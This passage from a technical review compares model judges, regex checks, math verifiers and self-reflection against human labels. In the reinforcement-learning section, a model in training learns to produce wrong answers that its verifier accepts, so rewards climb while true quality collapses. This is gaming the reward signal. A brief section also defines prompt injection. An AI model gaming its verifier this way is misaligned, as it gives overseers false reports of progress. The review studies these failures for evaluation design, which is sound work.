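Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to agreement by chance, but on MT-Bench chance explains only a small part of it. If the three possible labels (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The reported kappa is about 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement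 of one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that judge and human agree on about 65% of all comparisons.

The "85% agreement" figure therefore overstates how good the judges are, mainly because they often disagree with people about whether two answers are equally good. This matters a lot for ranking similar models and less for catching a clearly bad email. For the same reason, 33 to 41 points is not a standard correction to subtract from other published figures.

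### Rankings that change with the test

A developer who picks a judge by its rank on one benchmark may get a poor judge for another task. In their abstract, Norman and colleagues report shifts of up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in their table of ranks Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The table in this section shows this judge and five others. Position bias measures how much a judge favors an answer because of its place in the prompt. Repeatability measures how well a judge's verdicts agree across identical runs, with 1 as perfect agreement.

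| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias | Repeatability on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.992 |

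Some of the changes in rank between benchmarks mean little. On MT-Bench, neighbors in the ranking of 21 judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, so a tiny change can move a judge several places. But the benchmarks also measure different things. MT-Bench measures how often a judge agrees with human preferences, while JudgeBench measures how often it picks the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons but picked the correct answer on only 66% of JudgeBench items, where guessing would give about 50%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

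For the telephone company, JudgeBench is the better guide to whether a judge will detect a wrong notice period, though MT-Bench may be more useful for assessing how it judges tone.

### Position and length

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The bias is the distance from one half, so Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 means that it chose one position about 69% of the time. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, had a bias of 0.125.

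Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges that the researchers ran several times. Its repeatability was 0.992, meaning that it nearly always gave the same verdict when given the same pair of answers in the same order. Like Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both highly repeatable and strongly biased. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so developers who test only repeatability can end up choosing one of the worst judges.

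Difficult questions make many judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 4% to 2%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the cost of judging. This bias doesn't arise in most live checks, because the judge scores a single output.

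Earlier studies also found that judges preferred longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with work from 2023 in which such effects accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance. The two figures are on different scales, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the researchers used only one prompt. Still, a developer who uses a recent model to compare answers has less reason to worry about length than the older studies suggest.

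Norman and colleagues turn their results into a minimum procedure for testing a judge before using it:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside raw agreement.
2. Present each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with randomness turned down and stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
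5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last limit is generous, since a bias of 0.09 still means one position wins 59% of the time. The procedure also assumes the judge compares pairs, so a company with a yes-or-no judge would have to replace the second and fifth steps with its own tests. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning to keep conditions equal, which may have made some judges perform worse than they would in normal use.

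### Asking the same judge again

A language model acting as a judge can return different verdicts on the same text, even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. But providers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, and these can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

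Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, and counted how often the verdict differed from the most common one. The average was 13.6%. The median across questions was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may come from position bias rather than chance.

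*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs and varied on the other 10. The two competing models finished in the same order in every run, because a few changed verdicts barely affect a total over 50 pairs. A judge can therefore rank models consistently and still be unreliable on a single item, such as a customer's email.

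Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps, but the gains shrink quickly. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 87% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, 15 runs reached only 90%. Voting also removes only random error. If a judge consistently accepts a refund promise that it should reject, the majority verdict will still be wrong after 11 runs.

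### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Model judges give much more consistent verdicts when they answer yes-or-no questions about a single text than when they compare similar answers. Shergadwala had four models judge 320 generated performance reviews and career statements against a list of questions such as "Is the word count ≤ 200?" and "Does the output have a constructive tone?" Each model judged each text 90 times at a temperature of zero. The verdicts on a given question agreed more than 99% of the time on average. For the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined several requirements.

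The judges' explanations were far less stable than their verdicts. On the 200-word limit, an average of only 19% of a judge's explanations gave its most common word count. A judge might report 185 words on one run and 192 on another and answer "yes" both times. Since a text has only one word count, most of those explanations were wrong, even if the verdict was right.

Variation in reasons isn't always a fault. When Shergadwala asked judges whether a career statement was action-oriented, their explanations matched only 35% of the time, partly because they quoted different verbs as evidence, as two careful human readers might. The study measured only stability, not how often the verdicts were correct.

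Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything it can determine, such as word counts, valid JSON and exact phrases, and using judges only for tone and meaning. The word counts support this advice. If a company relied on a judge for them and kept the judge's explanations as a record of why a text was approved, it would be storing invented numbers.

### Changes in layout and wording

A model judge's verdict should not depend on details of layout such as blank lines. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research institute RAND that tests how reliable judges are. The software alters an output's layout, paraphrases it, changes its length, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict changes. It then counts how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

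In a test of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four. On three of the benchmarks, average results were lowest after changes in layout, such as extra spaces or indentation, and paraphrases did less harm. The judges were also more robust when answering yes-or-no safety questions than when grading school essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of the paraphrased essays.

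These figures are rough because most tests used ten samples, so one changed verdict moves a result by ten percentage points. The essay results also look worse than they are because a grade of 4 instead of 5 counts as a complete failure. On average, the judges' grades were within half a point of the expected ones.

The most useful results for someone who runs a check concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of agents at work to break a rule and 16 to follow it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and passed 15 of the 16 acceptable records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but passed only 12 acceptable records. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did best, each catching 14 violations and passing 15 acceptable records. If a larger test showed the same pattern, Claude would suit a company that worries about blocking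 acceptable work, and Gemini would suit one that worries about missing violations.

In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave verdicts in which the score didn't match the written reasoning, a fault that can't be detected from the score alone. The researchers replaced Sonnet with Opus 4.5 for these records.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning but different wording and tried them on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. A company that rewrites its judge's prompt should therefore treat it as a new judge and repeat its tests.

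### Basic safety and quality checks

Judges can do very well on simple questions about outputs that are clearly good or bad. Biskupski and Kleber compiled 534 examples in eight categories. Six covered undesired content, such as instructions for illegal acts, personal information and phishing messages. The other two covered whether two short statements meant the same thing and whether an answer was true according to a reference answer. A person labelled every example, and about half were bad.

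They scored the judges with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best judge, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step, had an F1 of 0.96. Several openly available models with 32 billion parameters or more came close to the human labels, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Larger models benefited from detailed prompts, while most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions. The verdicts were also stable, with at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at a temperature of zero for every judge that reached the final stage.

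A judge with an F1 of 0.96 on a test sample can have much lower precision in live use, where bad outputs may be rarer. If its precision and recall were both 0.96 on a sample that was half good and half bad, it would catch 96% of bad outputs and wrongly block 4% of good ones. Among 10,000 live outputs of which 1% are bad, it would block 96 bad and 396 good ones, for a precision of about 20%. But only 4 bad outputs would remain among the 9,508 that pass, or about 1 in 2,400 instead of 1 in 100. That is a good result for a company that has the staff to review the 5% of its emails that the judge would block.

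The figure probably overstates the judges' performance slightly. The researchers removed models that were inaccurate, slow, unable to follow the format or blocked by their provider's content filters, which left only 12 of the 37 for the final stage. They chose these 12 using parts of the same data that they used for the final scores. They also gave less weight to categories with fewer usable verdicts, so refusals and unreadable answers seem to reduce a category's weight instead of counting as errors. They did not test deliberate deception, although people can write text that misleads a judge.

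The models in the study are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench suggest this, with a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

### A judge for the judge

Having a model judge review its own verdict made the results worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt that Biskupski and Kleber tested. They gave each of six models the original task and its own first answer, with instructions to correct any mistakes in the reasoning or the verdict. F1 fell by about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by more for the two smallest models. Qwen2.5 7B also made many more formatting errors, because the review prompt was longer and more complicated.

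The researchers suggest that the first answer is usually the best the model can do, and that asking for corrections disturbs it. The second judge was the same model as the first and had no new information, so it had little chance of judging better. The experiment didn't test a second judge that was a different model or had access to the contract.

### Open-ended judgment

Judges do much worse at deciding which of two ideas is more promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals that a language model had written and experienced researchers had scored. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most of the other models, including some that lead on other benchmarks, were statistically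 indistinguishable from guessing.

People also find this task hard. Before any discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements with a partner and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points on a five-point scale. The models therefore did poorly on the cases that people found clearest.

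Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it and too little to whether the research was worth doing. A model that judges replies to customers could make a similar mistake by scoring a draft that answers every point in the customer's message above a shorter one that solves the problem.

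With 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap between 60% and 77% could be considerably smaller or larger. Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

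## Pattern checks and model judges tested on the same outputs

A fair comparison of a pattern check and a model judge requires running both on the same outputs and comparing each with human labels. Researchers have done this mostly to measure models, not to block their output. They needed to know whether a model had refused a request or which answer it had given, and whether a regular expression, which takes less compute, could replace a model judge.

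### Recognizing refusals

One way to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests is to count the stock phrases that many refusals contain. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 200 responses from 32 models to requests for toxin designs. Two people labeled each response as a refusal or as compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of the responses (a kappa of 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion.

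The researchers then ran three checks on the same responses. The first flagged any response that contained one of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The second was GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples. The third was a small judge model from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals. This judge has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human labels.

| Check | Accuracy | Kappa | Refusals missed (of 94) | Compliant responses called refusals (of 106) |
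|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 77.5% | 0.54 | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 0.88 | 10 | 2 |
| Small trained judge | 90.0% | 0.80 | 7 | 13 |

Nearly all the phrase list's errors are missed refusals. When it flags a response, it is right 93% of the time, but it finds only 56% of the refusals, because models often decline indirectly, in words that aren't on the list. It flagged 28.5% of the responses as refusals, while the true figure was 47%. The small judge's estimate of 50% was closer than GPT-4o's 43%, even though the small judge made more mistakes (20 against 12), because the refusals it missed partly offset the responses it wrongly counted as refusals. This only helps someone who needs the overall rate and doesn't act on individual responses.

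The final label always matched at least one of the two people, so on average each person agreed with it on about 95% of the responses, slightly more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that it did better than a person, even though it is higher than the 0.81 between the two people. Quan and colleagues still chose the small judge for their full set of about 20,000 responses, because it runs on a single graphics processor and every call to GPT-4o costs money.

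Judges can also err in the opposite direction from the phrase list. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a panel of three model judges that decides by majority. Three of the researchers labeled 50 responses, and the panel agreed with their majority label on 45. In the other five cases, the panel called the response a refusal and most of the researchers didn't. These were hard cases, since the researchers had split two to one on each. The panel agreed with the researchers on all 39 responses that they labeled unanimously.

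Some of these errors may come from different definitions of a refusal. SORRY-Bench's human labelers were instructed to count a response as compliance only if it contains substantial content that directly resolves the request, so nonsense counts as a refusal. A judge trained on such labels will flag some responses that other people wouldn't call refusals, which could explain part of the 13 in the table.

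A weak judge can be worse than a regular expression. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared several judges with human labels on responses to ten prompts. ChatGPT-5's verdicts correlated with the labels at about 0.98, GLM-4's at about 0.79 and a regular expression's at about 0.75. Smaller open models did worse or were inconsistent, and GPT-oss had a negative correlation. Ten prompts are too few to rank these models, but enough to show that a judge isn't always better than a regular expression. The difficult responses included some that began with a warning and then gave substantial help. A regular expression that matches "I cannot" would flag "I cannot recommend this, but here is how it works" as a refusal.

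### Extracting an answer from free text

Grading a test means finding the answer in the model's text and comparing it with the answer key. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, compares regular expressions with model judges on this task. The developers took 100 questions from each of four tests: MMLU and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Three models answered all 400 questions, with instructions to finish with "the answer is X". One person marked whether each of the 1,200 answers matched the key. The developers also checked the answers with regular expressions from an earlier project and with three large models, whose verdicts they averaged.

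The table shows the percentage of answers that each method marked as correct on two of the tests.

| Test | Model | Regular expressions | Judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 92% | 92% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3 32B | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

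On Llama's GSM8K answers, the regular expressions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the person's marks. The judges' correlation was above 0.96 for every model and test. The regular expressions did worse mainly because the models put their answers in bold, italics or boxes that the expressions didn't cover.

Together, the published accuracies and correlations imply that the regular expressions never accepted a wrong answer. Their only errors were rejecting 128 of the 885 correct answers, so they recognized about 86% of the correct answers.

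These errors can change which model looks better. On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen when regular expressions marked the answers but five points lower when a person did, because the expressions favored Gemma for keeping to the requested format. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the expressions gave the same marks as the person for all of Gemma's answers, and were slightly more accurate than the model judges, which accepted a few wrong answers. Only one person marked the answers, so there is no measure of agreement between people, but there is little room for disagreement about whether an answer matches a key.

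Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) also trace the gap to one model's way of writing. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, they examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. They gave three models each question with and without its image and sorted the questions into categories by how much the image helped. They graded the answers twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a program that looks for the letter of the chosen option.

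Switching from the judge to the program moved 122 questions (8.1%) to a different category. GPT-5-nano caused all of these changes, because it answered about 10% of the questions in prose that the program couldn't parse. For the other two models, the two methods always gave the same result. The audit's conclusions stayed the same, since no category's share changed by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so they measured how often the two methods differ but not how often each is right. On a second benchmark, with yes-or-no questions, the program extracted nothing because the answers contained no option letters.

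A grader that can't find an answer in a response should report that it found none instead of marking the response wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does this for its multiple-choice questions. Six regular expressions cover the common answer formats, and a single model judge receives only the responses that match none of them. The results record which method produced each verdict and how many responses remain unscored, so readers can distinguish what a model knows from how it formats its answers.

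Three judges from different companies grade its short-answer questions by comparing each response with a list of expected answers. During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same unlisted answer, and found that the lists were missing some valid synonyms. An answer key can be incomplete in the same way as a list of forbidden phrases.

### Verifying mathematical answers

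Mathematical answers are harder to match than option letters because the same value can be written in many ways. If the key gives π/4 and the model answers 45°, a program that compares the text will reject the answer, even though the angles are equal. Huang and colleagues studied this problem with 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o labeled the answers by comparing them with the key. Two people checked its labels on 1,000 examples, including some from a science collection, and agreed with them almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93).

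The researchers tested three rule-based verifiers, programs that use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The 86% average recall (the share of correct answers accepted) mentioned earlier applies only to the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and averaged 92% and 93%. Recall fell to between 78% and 88% on the hardest of the four collections, and to between 35% and 58% on the science questions. Precision stayed at 98% or more throughout.

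Rule-based verifiers also reject more correct answers as generators improve. One of the two better verifiers accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from models trained to reason at length, and a larger share from weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and can be written in more ways. A verifier that works well today may therefore become less reliable when the company upgrades its generator.

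Small language models can identify some of the correct answers that rule-based verifiers reject. Huang and colleagues tested several models on only the answers that the best rule-based verifier had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. A general-purpose reasoning model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct answers, with a precision of 79%. A smaller model called general-verifier, which another group had trained for this task, accepted 86%, with a precision of 90%.

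This suggests a hybrid in which the rules check each answer first and a model reviews only the answers they reject. Since the model can overturn rejections but not acceptances, the hybrid can't wrongly reject more answers than the rules alone, but it can wrongly accept more. The hybrid used for most of the analysis combined the rules with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It raised average recall from 93% to 96%, with average precision of 98% and precision of 95% on the hardest collection. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from about 0.5% to 2%.

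Without the rules, the same small model recognized only 76% of the correct answers, fewer than any of the rule-based verifiers did on average. The researchers attribute this to small models overcomplicating easy cases.

### Training against a verifier

Verifiers matter most in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model answers many problems and a verifier's judgments serve as rewards. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so the model learns a mistake when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and an example is wasted if the verifier rejects a correct one.

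Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different verifiers. The table shows the resulting scores: the average over six tests for mathematics, and the GPQA-Diamond score for science. The researchers ran the mathematics experiment with two collections of problems.

| Verifier during training | Mathematics, first collection | Mathematics, second collection | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
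| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the 1.5-billion reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the researchers' own trained verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The hybrid did better than the rules alone in most runs. The gain was largest in science, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers. On the first mathematics collection, adding the reasoning model raised the score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Training longer with the rules alone did not close the gap.

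The exception is the last row, the 1.5-billion reasoning model that the researchers had further trained to verify answers. On the fixed test set, its precision on the answers that the rules had rejected rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But during reinforcement learning, the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that this verifier accepted. After about 450 steps on the first collection, the rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades on samples of the same answers showed no matching improvement. Then the true quality of the answers collapsed. The same thing happened with the second collection and with the science questions, where the final model scored below the starting model.

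A better score on the fixed test set therefore did not make the verifier safer to train against. A low score did not predict exploitation either, since the original reasoning model scored lower and the model in training did not exploit it. General-verifier scored much higher than both and was not exploited either. The original reasoning model accepted many wrong answers that the researchers had designed to deceive it, so they suspect it went unexploited only because the model in training was too weak to find its flaws.

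xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted deception better than the other verifiers. In a further training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's grading. Huang and colleagues think that when a verifier writes out its reasoning, a deceptive answer can influence that reasoning before the verdict. If so, asking a judge to reason first, which slightly improved average accuracy in Biskupski and Kleber's tests, also makes it easier to deceive when the generator is optimized to get past it. However, one training run is limited evidence for this.

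A company that uses a fixed generator to write emails doesn't train it on the verdicts, so this kind of exploitation can't develop in the same way. It becomes possible if the company later trains on the accepted drafts or rewrites the generator's prompt until more drafts pass.

### A case where patterns win

One-word outputs can be easier to check with a pattern than with a model judge. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process, such as a web page. To measure how often attacks succeeded, they had to determine whether the model's output answered the user's request or the attacker's.

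In one benchmark, many outputs were single words such as "yes" or "no". The researchers report that model judges often mistook legitimate one-word answers for the result of an attack, which made the defenses look worse than they were. A simple keyword search also made errors, because words such as "positive" can appear by chance in a harmless explanation. The researchers settled on matching keywords at word boundaries, with a strict threshold for how many words must overlap.

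They don't give error rates for either method on this benchmark, and they write earlier in the same section that they used a judge for it, so this is weak evidence. Their judge did work well on longer outputs. Its agreement with a human review had a kappa of 0.92 on a sample of 100 from two other benchmarks.

Judges can be accurate on short outputs. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge that checked whether answers were correct was right about 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones. The judges in the prompt-injection tests instead had to identify which of two requests a "no" was answering, which is hard to tell from a single word.

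### What decides which method wins

The accuracy of a pattern check depends more on the generator's formatting than on the difficulty of the questions. The regular expressions did far worse on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, than on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. Where a model kept to the expected format, as Gemma did on three of the four tests, the expressions matched the person's judgements exactly, so a model judge could only add errors. A developer can often improve a pattern check more by making the generator use a fixed format than by writing more patterns.

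Model judges do better than pattern checks when the same content can take many forms, as with indirect refusals and equivalent mathematical expressions. But the judge has to be good enough for the task, and the question must have a clear correct answer. *PsychoSafe* (2026) had two people rate responses. They agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal (a kappa of 0.85), but only weakly on its psychological grounding (0.20) and relevance (0.29), which they scored from 1 to 5. The model judges also agreed well with people on refusals and less well on the other two criteria. Kappa exaggerates this contrast, because it counts a 4 instead of a 5 as a complete disagreement. Still, when people disagree with each other this much, a judge's low agreement with them is only weak evidence about the judge's quality.

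### From grading answers to blocking outputs

The near-perfect precision of patterns in answer grading doesn't carry over to live blocking. A grading pattern describes the right answer, so an unexpected format causes a false block, whereas a live-blocking pattern usually describes something forbidden, so an unexpected format causes a miss. In the EPAM experiment with email drafts, for example, every miss came from formatting or wording that the patterns didn't cover. Refusal detection is a better guide to live blocking than mathematics grading is, because it also involves searching free prose for one kind of content, and the phrase list missed 44% of refusals. Schema checks are an exception, because they describe the permitted output, as an answer key does.

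The judges' results apply only partly to live judges, which rarely have an answer key and may have to decide whether something is harmful. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorted responses from safety tests into five levels. At one boundary between levels, its kappa with human labels was 0.61, compared with 0.56 between two people. Both are far below the 0.93 for GPT-4o's labels of mathematical answers. The judge gave no valid verdict on 30 of the 170 responses in the sample because a content policy blocked them.

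The direction of a judge's errors also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts with those of two people on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge passed a response that the people considered unsafe.

The 93% figure also depends on the sample, which had 100 responses the judge had called safe and 100 it had called unsafe. Of those it had called safe, 13% were actually unsafe. If the judge called 900 of 1,000 responses safe and had the same error rates, it would catch 99 unsafe responses and miss 117, for a recall of 46%. In ordinary customer email, far fewer of the drafts the judge passed would be unsafe, but a balanced sample can't show how many.

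The hybrid also needs to change when the rules are a list of forbidden phrases. In mathematics, the judge has to review only the rules' rejections, because their acceptances are nearly always right. With forbidden phrases, the passes are doubtful. A judge that reviewed only the blocked emails could clear some false blocks, but it would miss any refund promise whose wording wasn't on the list. Catching those would require it to review the emails that the patterns passed, which is nearly all of them, so the patterns would save very little of the cost of running the judge.

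## Reflection: asking a model to check its own answer

In reflection, the model that generated an output reviews it and may revise it. This is easy to add because it needs only one extra prompt, such as "Review your answer and correct any mistakes", and no second model or list of patterns. But the model can also spoil correct answers, so reflection helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

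### Four procedures with one name

Researchers and developers use the terms "reflection", "self-correction" and "self-check" for at least four procedures, which differ mainly in what information the model has when it reviews its answer.

| Procedure | What the model sees | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Review within one chain of reasoning | Everything it has written so far on the problem | None |
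| Second prompt in the same conversation | The request, its answer and an instruction to review it | None |
| Same model in a fresh context | The answer and a rule to apply | Only the rule |
| Revision after external feedback | Its answer and, for example, a failed test | The test result |

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, review their steps without a special prompt. They may write "wait", recompute a sum and carry on.

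A model can judge its own output in a fresh context. The "self check output" feature of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit sends a model the draft and the deploying company's policy and asks whether to block the message. The toolkit uses the model that wrote the draft unless the developer names another. This check produces a verdict but no revision, and the model may favor its own writing. Like any other judge, the model also needs the contract to check a notice period.

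In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model's revision of its own answer without external feedback. (This is a different Huang from the one whose group tested mathematics verifiers.) They count another model's comments as external feedback, although these are still only a model's opinion.

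### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 made reflection popular. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts to have one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using the feedback. The last two steps repeat, with all earlier versions and feedback in the prompt, until the model finds nothing more to improve or has completed four rounds.

The feedback prompt contains examples of specific comments. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, a good comment recommends the formula n(n+1)/2 instead of just asking for faster code. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43 with specific feedback, 31 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

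Self-Refine did best on tasks without a single correct answer. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These two figures add up to 100, as they do for the other models on this task, so they seem to be the percentages of direct comparisons that the original and refined replies won.

On school mathematics, reflection raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT checked its own mathematics answers, its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of them, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. The gain exceeded five points when an external source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

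In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model tries a task and an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. In one household simulation, the model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, but it picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. It wrote in its note that it should find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded.

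The loop needs a signal that an attempt has failed, and the source of that signal depends on the task:

| Task | Signal of failure |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | The answer doesn't match the known correct one |
| Household simulation (ALFWorld) | The model repeats an action with the same result more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions; in another version, a language model decides |
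| Programming | The program fails unit tests that the model wrote itself |

Only the first signal requires knowing the answer. The unit tests are small programs that call the code with a given input and compare the result with an expected one. They are a mixed case, because a model wrote them but a computer runs them.

Shinn and colleagues measured how much the tests contribute, using GPT-4 on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the whole loop. Without the tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it. With the tests but without the written notes, it solved 60%. These differences are uncertain because eight percentage points is only four problems.

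Tests that the model writes can also be wrong. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were incorrect, and Reflexion solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-4 alone (77% against 80%). On another set, about 1% were incorrect, and Reflexion solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

### What the answer key contributed

In the HotpotQA experiment, Reflexion retried only the questions that the model had answered incorrectly, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues objected that a deployed system can't do this, because nobody would need the model if the correct answers were already known. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise their answers up to twice, both with and without using the answer key to decide when to stop.

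| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing could produce most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Two different random guesses from those four would include the correct one half the time, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Guessing would bring GPT-4 to 91%, more than it achieved by reflecting.

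Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make reflection look useful. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text that included up to 30 given concepts. In their rerun with the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. When they put better instructions in the first prompt, the first answer included 82%, and revision with the original feedback prompts lowered this to 75%.

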